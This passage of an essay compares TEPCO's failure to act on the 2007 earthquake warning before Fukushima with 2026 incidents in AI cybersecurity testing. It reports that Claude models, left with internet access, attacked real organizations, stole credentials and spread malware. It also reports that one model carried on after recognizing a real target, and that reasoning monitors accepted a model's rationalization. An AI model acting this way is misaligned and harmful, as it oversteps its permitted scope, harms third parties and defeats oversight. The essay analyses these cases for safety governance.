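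Nobody overruled him because regulation was weak. The Investigation Committee found that NISA had been too busy with Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and other matters to build up its expertise, and that it waited for companies to submit their back-check reports. The committee also suggested that officials had left protection against severe accidents to the companies because the government had told courts for years that the existing rules were sufficient, and stricter rules might have looked like an admission that they were not.

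Financial pressure is a plausible explanation but harder to establish. TEPCO was paying for fuel to replace the output of its idle reactors, and admitting that Fukushima Daiichi faced a 15.7 m flood might have led to calls to close that plant too. In a statement read in court in 2018, Yamashita said that his boss had abruptly postponed the tsunami measures (The Asahi Shimbun's *Court accepts statement in TEPCO trial to show negligence* (2018)). He also told prosecutors that he felt uncomfortable with the 15.7 m figure and thought it unrealistic to build for it. He may have doubted the estimate, thought the work too expensive, or both. Cost alone is a poor explanation, however, because TEPCO did not take the cheap precautions either.

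### Tokai-2 and the case for the defence

Another utility, the Japan Atomic Power Company, strengthened the tsunami defenses at its Tokai-2 plant, on the same coast about 100 miles south of Fukushima Daiichi. In 2007 a new estimate by the local prefecture raised the expected tsunami height there from 4.9 to 5.7 m, and the company began building higher walls around the seawater pumps. It also waterproofed building entrances between December 2008 and September 2009, for 33 million yen.

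The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 m at Tokai-2. The wall was in place, but workers had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pump pits. Water entered the other pit and disabled a pump that cooled one of the three emergency diesel generators, but the other two kept working. Acton and Hibbs judge that the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators without the upgrades.

Tokai-2 faced a much easier test because the sea never reached its main buildings. At Fukushima Daiichi, doors and seals would have had to hold back several metres of water. But most of the water that reached the diesel generators there entered through ground-floor air intakes, and TEPCO could have raised those or put spare generators on higher ground. The company conceded in 2013 that watertight battery rooms and backup power might have prevented the worst of the accident.

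TEPCO's strongest defence is that the science was uncertain. One expert it consulted in 2008 thought the back-check should include an earthquake off Fukushima, while another called it a difficult question. No official body had predicted a magnitude 9.0 earthquake that would break several sections of the plate boundary at once, so the 2011 tsunami matched neither of the 2008 calculations. A breakwater begun in July 2008 would not have been ready until 2012. These are good reasons to forgive TEPCO for not predicting the earthquake or finishing a breakwater in time, but they do not excuse it for leaving the generators and batteries exposed while it waited for a better estimate.

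TEPCO also argued that its site was not unusually low, because the ground at Fukushima Daiichi stood well above the official tsunami estimate, with proportionally more clearance than at the Onagawa plant further north. But that comparison depends on the estimate being correct. Onagawa's main buildings stood at 14.8 m, and a tsunami of 13.8 m did not reach them.

### The courts

Japanese judges have disagreed about how much TEPCO's managers could have foreseen. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata of professional negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025, after Katsumata's death.

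The civil cases have been less consistent. The Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022) held that the state did not owe compensation for failing to use its regulatory powers, because a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami. A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered the three men and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) quotes the court's finding that they "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety".

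The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025, holding that the managers could not have foreseen the accident, according to the blog post *Court Denies Responsibility of TEPCO Managers* (2025). Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, told AFP that the ruling would make nuclear operators more complacent and that nobody had ever accurately predicted a major earthquake (AFP, via Terra Daily).

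Kawai's objection shows why the rulings on managers' personal liability don't settle what precautions engineers should take. A court may reasonably want firm evidence that a particular danger was coming before it holds a manager liable, but engineers who wait for equally firm evidence before waterproofing a generator room will usually be too late.

### After 2011

Before the accident, as TEPCO noted, Japanese law generally left it to the owner of an existing plant to reassess its tsunami safety. Parliament changed this in 2012. New safety standards now apply to existing plants too, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA and the NSC, can order a plant to stop operating if it doesn't meet them. TEPCO had to satisfy the new regulator before it restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 in 2026, the company's first restart since the accident.

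## What the case can teach about warning shots in AI

Writers on AI safety have borrowed a lot from nuclear history, though mostly from the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Most of their themes are the invention of nuclear weapons, Cold War strategy and international bodies such as the IAEA. A newer group of researchers studies how governments regulate nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Some suggest that AI developers should have to show in advance that their risks are below a set limit, and that they should report near misses as well as accidents.

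AI Impacts, a research group, includes the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in a catalogue of past warnings. The group describes the harm as too small to measure and notes that the accident reinforced safety rules that were already getting stricter. Similarly, the 2007 earthquake in Japan added work to a review that had already begun.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on Fukushima itself, citing research by Juraku and Sugawara. They found that Japan's nuclear governance before 2011 encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues worry that AI companies could fall into the same habit when they use their most advanced models internally, out of regulators' sight. No published work seems to apply the 2007 earthquake to AI in detail, so nobody has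 yet had a chance to criticize the comparison that follows.

### Was 2007 a good warning shot?

A warning shot is a limited failure that reveals a larger danger early enough for people to act on it. Some people who worry about AI expect governments to do little until one happens. Others doubt that one would help and have proposed eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The 2007 earthquake meets most of these criteria.

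| Criterion | What it requires | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Such an event has a good chance of happening | Met: two other plants had recently exceeded their design levels |
| Timely | People still have time to act | Met for small works, but not for a breakwater |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Partly met: the fire was on television, but the radiation harmed nobody |
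| Sudden | The event happens over a short time | Met |
| Unexpected | The event contradicts what people believed | Met for TEPCO and the government, but not for their critics |
| Attributed | People connect the event with the technology | Met, though they blamed earthquake estimates in particular |
| Backlash | People turn against the technology | Mostly unmet outside the local area |
| Response available | A workable policy is ready | Met: the back-check was under way |

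Whether the warning came in time depends on the remedy. The tsunami came nearly 44 months after the earthquake. TEPCO's engineers thought a seawall and breakwater would take about four years, so even work begun on the day of the earthquake would have finished a few months late. But the owner of Tokai-2 waterproofed the plant's building entrances in less than a year.

Surprise should make people reconsider their beliefs, but they can choose how much to reconsider. The government and TEPCO had insisted that the site was seismically safe, according to The Japan Times (2017), so they had the most to reconsider. Ishibashi, who wrote that he had warned of a major earthquake in the region around Kashiwazaki, was not surprised. TEPCO could accept that it had misjudged the faults near one plant and still trust its estimates of other hazards.

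The backlash was weak. The authorities kept one plant shut, but in February 2011 NISA still allowed Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years. It is less clear that a stronger backlash was necessary. Backlash is a sensible criterion for people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI, because stopping it requires strong public support. But protecting a generator from water does not require anyone to oppose nuclear power, and Tokai-2's owner did it without a backlash.

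### Did the ready-made review point the wrong way?

Having a response ready should help, but in 2007 it may also have focused attention on earthquakes, the hazard people had just survived, at the expense of tsunamis. The back-check review left tsunamis until last, and the extra seismic surveys after the earthquake delayed that work further.

This argument has limits. The back-check was also the reason TEPCO's engineers calculated a 15.7 m tsunami at all. The company had refused to run such a simulation in 2002, when it had no review to complete. Muto had also seen the result before he put off the work. Any regulator would probably have looked at shaking first after an earthquake damaged a plant, with or without a review in progress.

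The back-check therefore seems to have slowed the tsunami work without causing the decision to set it aside. A better response would have been to look for the same kind of mistake in estimates of other hazards. If NISA had asked in 2007 which other estimates depended on a short or incomplete record, tsunamis would have been near the top of the list, because the official method used only three or four centuries of written history.

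### A failed assumption in AI testing

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The case is useful for comparison because the harm was limited and the company published a lot about its response.

The tests measured how well a model could carry out a cyberattack, so the models ran without the safeguards that protect the released versions. Each had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake at an outside testing partner had left them connected. Some attacked real organizations while looking for the information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, and the company later found a fourth.

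Anthropic wrongly assumed that the test environment was sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on this one layer of defence. It was also relying, perhaps without saying so, on the models to stop if they realized they were attacking real targets. One model recognized that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not.

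The models obtained passwords and private data, and Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not noticed anything. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

In July Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model had stopped its attack once it realized its target was real, but this was partly luck. When researchers re-ran the model from earlier points in the same test, it continued the attack in most of these runs. AI developers have an advantage here because they can check whether a near miss was typical, whereas nobody could re-run the 2007 earthquake to see how often the plant would come through it. Such checks also fit the advice in *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and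 Cauwels, 2019), which warns that people confuse luck with skill and often need to judge a system by its prospects rather than its past results.

### Did Anthropic look beyond the fault?

Anthropic did much more than the narrow repair, which would have been to disconnect the internet and check the connection before each test. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, added monitors that can block a model's actions, and asked outside testers to tell models explicitly which systems they must not touch.

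The company first reviewed about 141,000 test records and later discovered that it had missed some. It then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incident as serious. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after an initial search of its own tests that it had no evidence that any model had attacked outsiders.

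Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had decided that the models had behaved badly by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and by pursuing their task recklessly. TEPCO's tsunami estimate needed this sort of re-examination in 2007. Anthropic's was far easier, since searching stored records costs much less than rebuilding a power plant.

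The comparison is less favorable to Anthropic if it starts a few months earlier. In April Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked its tests, especially those run by outside partners. TEPCO likewise worked hard on one danger while another remained. Anthropic began its search for incidents only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment.

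Parts of the problem remain. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but separate monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument. A second layer of defence adds little if the same error defeats both, as when one flood disables all the spare generators.

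Sealing the test environment would not have prevented every such incident either. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the model was supposed to have internet access.

### Limits, measurements and regulators

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, anyone could compare the measured 680 gal with the design value of 273. AI has no equivalent of the gal, a single unit for both the stress on a system and the stress it can withstand. Kierans and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which brings extra duties for the developer. This threshold measures the computation that went into a model, so it is more like a reactor's electrical output than its design basis.

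Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, as with the 80 and 30 per cent above, but they have no agreed limit to compare the result with. Anthropic said it was difficult to know how concerning the 30 per cent was, and described its ratings of the incidents as subjective. Without an agreed limit, it is easier to argue after a surprise that nothing fundamental has changed. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but were not a new kind of misbehaviour. That may well be right, but no measurement could settle it. TEPCO could not have made the same argument about the earthquake, because instruments at the plant recorded 606 gal against a design value of 167.

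The two fields also differ in what counts as an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other security-critical industries define incidents by clear criteria and include events that caused no harm. An earlier definition in the AI literature gave no clear way to decide whether an event was an incident. Without clear criteria, a company has more room to treat a near miss as a normal test result.

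The biggest difference may be who decides when to stop. In 2007 a government minister kept Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shut, and Unit 7 took almost two years to restart. In 2026 Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and resumed them by the end of August under rules it wrote itself. It agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and in October it gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. That is more access than many inspectors get, but METR has it because Anthropic agreed to give it.

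None of this means that numbers and regulators are enough. TEPCO had both, and it still waited.

### Act now or build resilience?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people should not wait for a clearer warning about AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI failures will probably be ambiguous and that governments often respond badly to shocks. Their example is Covid, which did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research. They want to halt the development of more powerful AI now and to have a response ready in case a warning does come.

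One of their arguments fits Fukushima well. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so early failures may look trivial compared with the danger. Flooding also has a cliff edge, so a tsunami that stops just below the main buildings does not show what another few metres would do.

They also compare AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the likely causes and fix them, whereas AI companies, they say, mostly retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic's 2026 investigation was more thorough than that description suggests, although it did not find a root cause. But the Japanese case shows that understanding a machine is not enough, since engineers in Japan already knew that water could disable a switchboard.

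Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think accidents with AI should be compared to those in nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. They recommend resilience, which means taking steps before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They list early warning systems and a duty to report adverse events among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations because a failure at one could then affect everyone.

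Fukushima offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Watertight rooms would have helped whichever tsunami estimate was right, and the fire engines were useful in an emergency they weren't bought for. The 2026 incidents fit their view less well. They expect an unreliable system to fail at less important tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, but the Claude models reached real companies' systems without anyone having decided to trust them with those systems.

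The main disagreement is whether people will be able to learn from the first very serious failure. Japan rewrote its nuclear law after Fukushima. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody will survive to make similar reforms. A reactor accident cannot settle the disagreement, because most of the country survives even a very bad one and can investigate it.

### The warnings nobody remembers

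People now see the 2007 earthquake as a warning largely because they know what happened in 2011. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Plants and Earthquakes*, strong shaking automatically shut down Japanese reactors in 2004, 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011. Few people outside the industry remember the shutdowns of 2004 or 2009. If the 2011 tsunami had come thirty years later, people might now cite the plant's performance in 2007 as an example of good engineering.

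Studying only disasters makes it hard to tell how well a warning predicts one. Suppose that 100 plants have a near miss and 5 of them have a disaster within the next few years. A historian who studies only those 5 will find a clear warning every time, but the manager of a plant that has just had a near miss faces a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If plants without a near miss have disasters at the same rate, a near miss does not help identify which plants are in danger. Nobody has these figures for nuclear plants, let alone for AI companies. Hatz notes a similar worry among researchers who draw lessons from nuclear history, which happened only once.

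This objection applies less to CNIC and Ishibashi because they gave their warnings before Fukushima. But opponents of nuclear power have a reason to call any accident a warning, and a fair test would also count the warnings that no disaster followed. The same is true for people who see each AI incident as a sign of catastrophe.

The selection problem is a good reason to doubt that a near miss predicts a disaster, but a weaker one for ignoring what the near miss directly revealed. The July 2007 readings would have proved TEPCO's earthquake estimate wrong even if no tsunami had come. Similarly, Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet, regardless of what its models do in the future.
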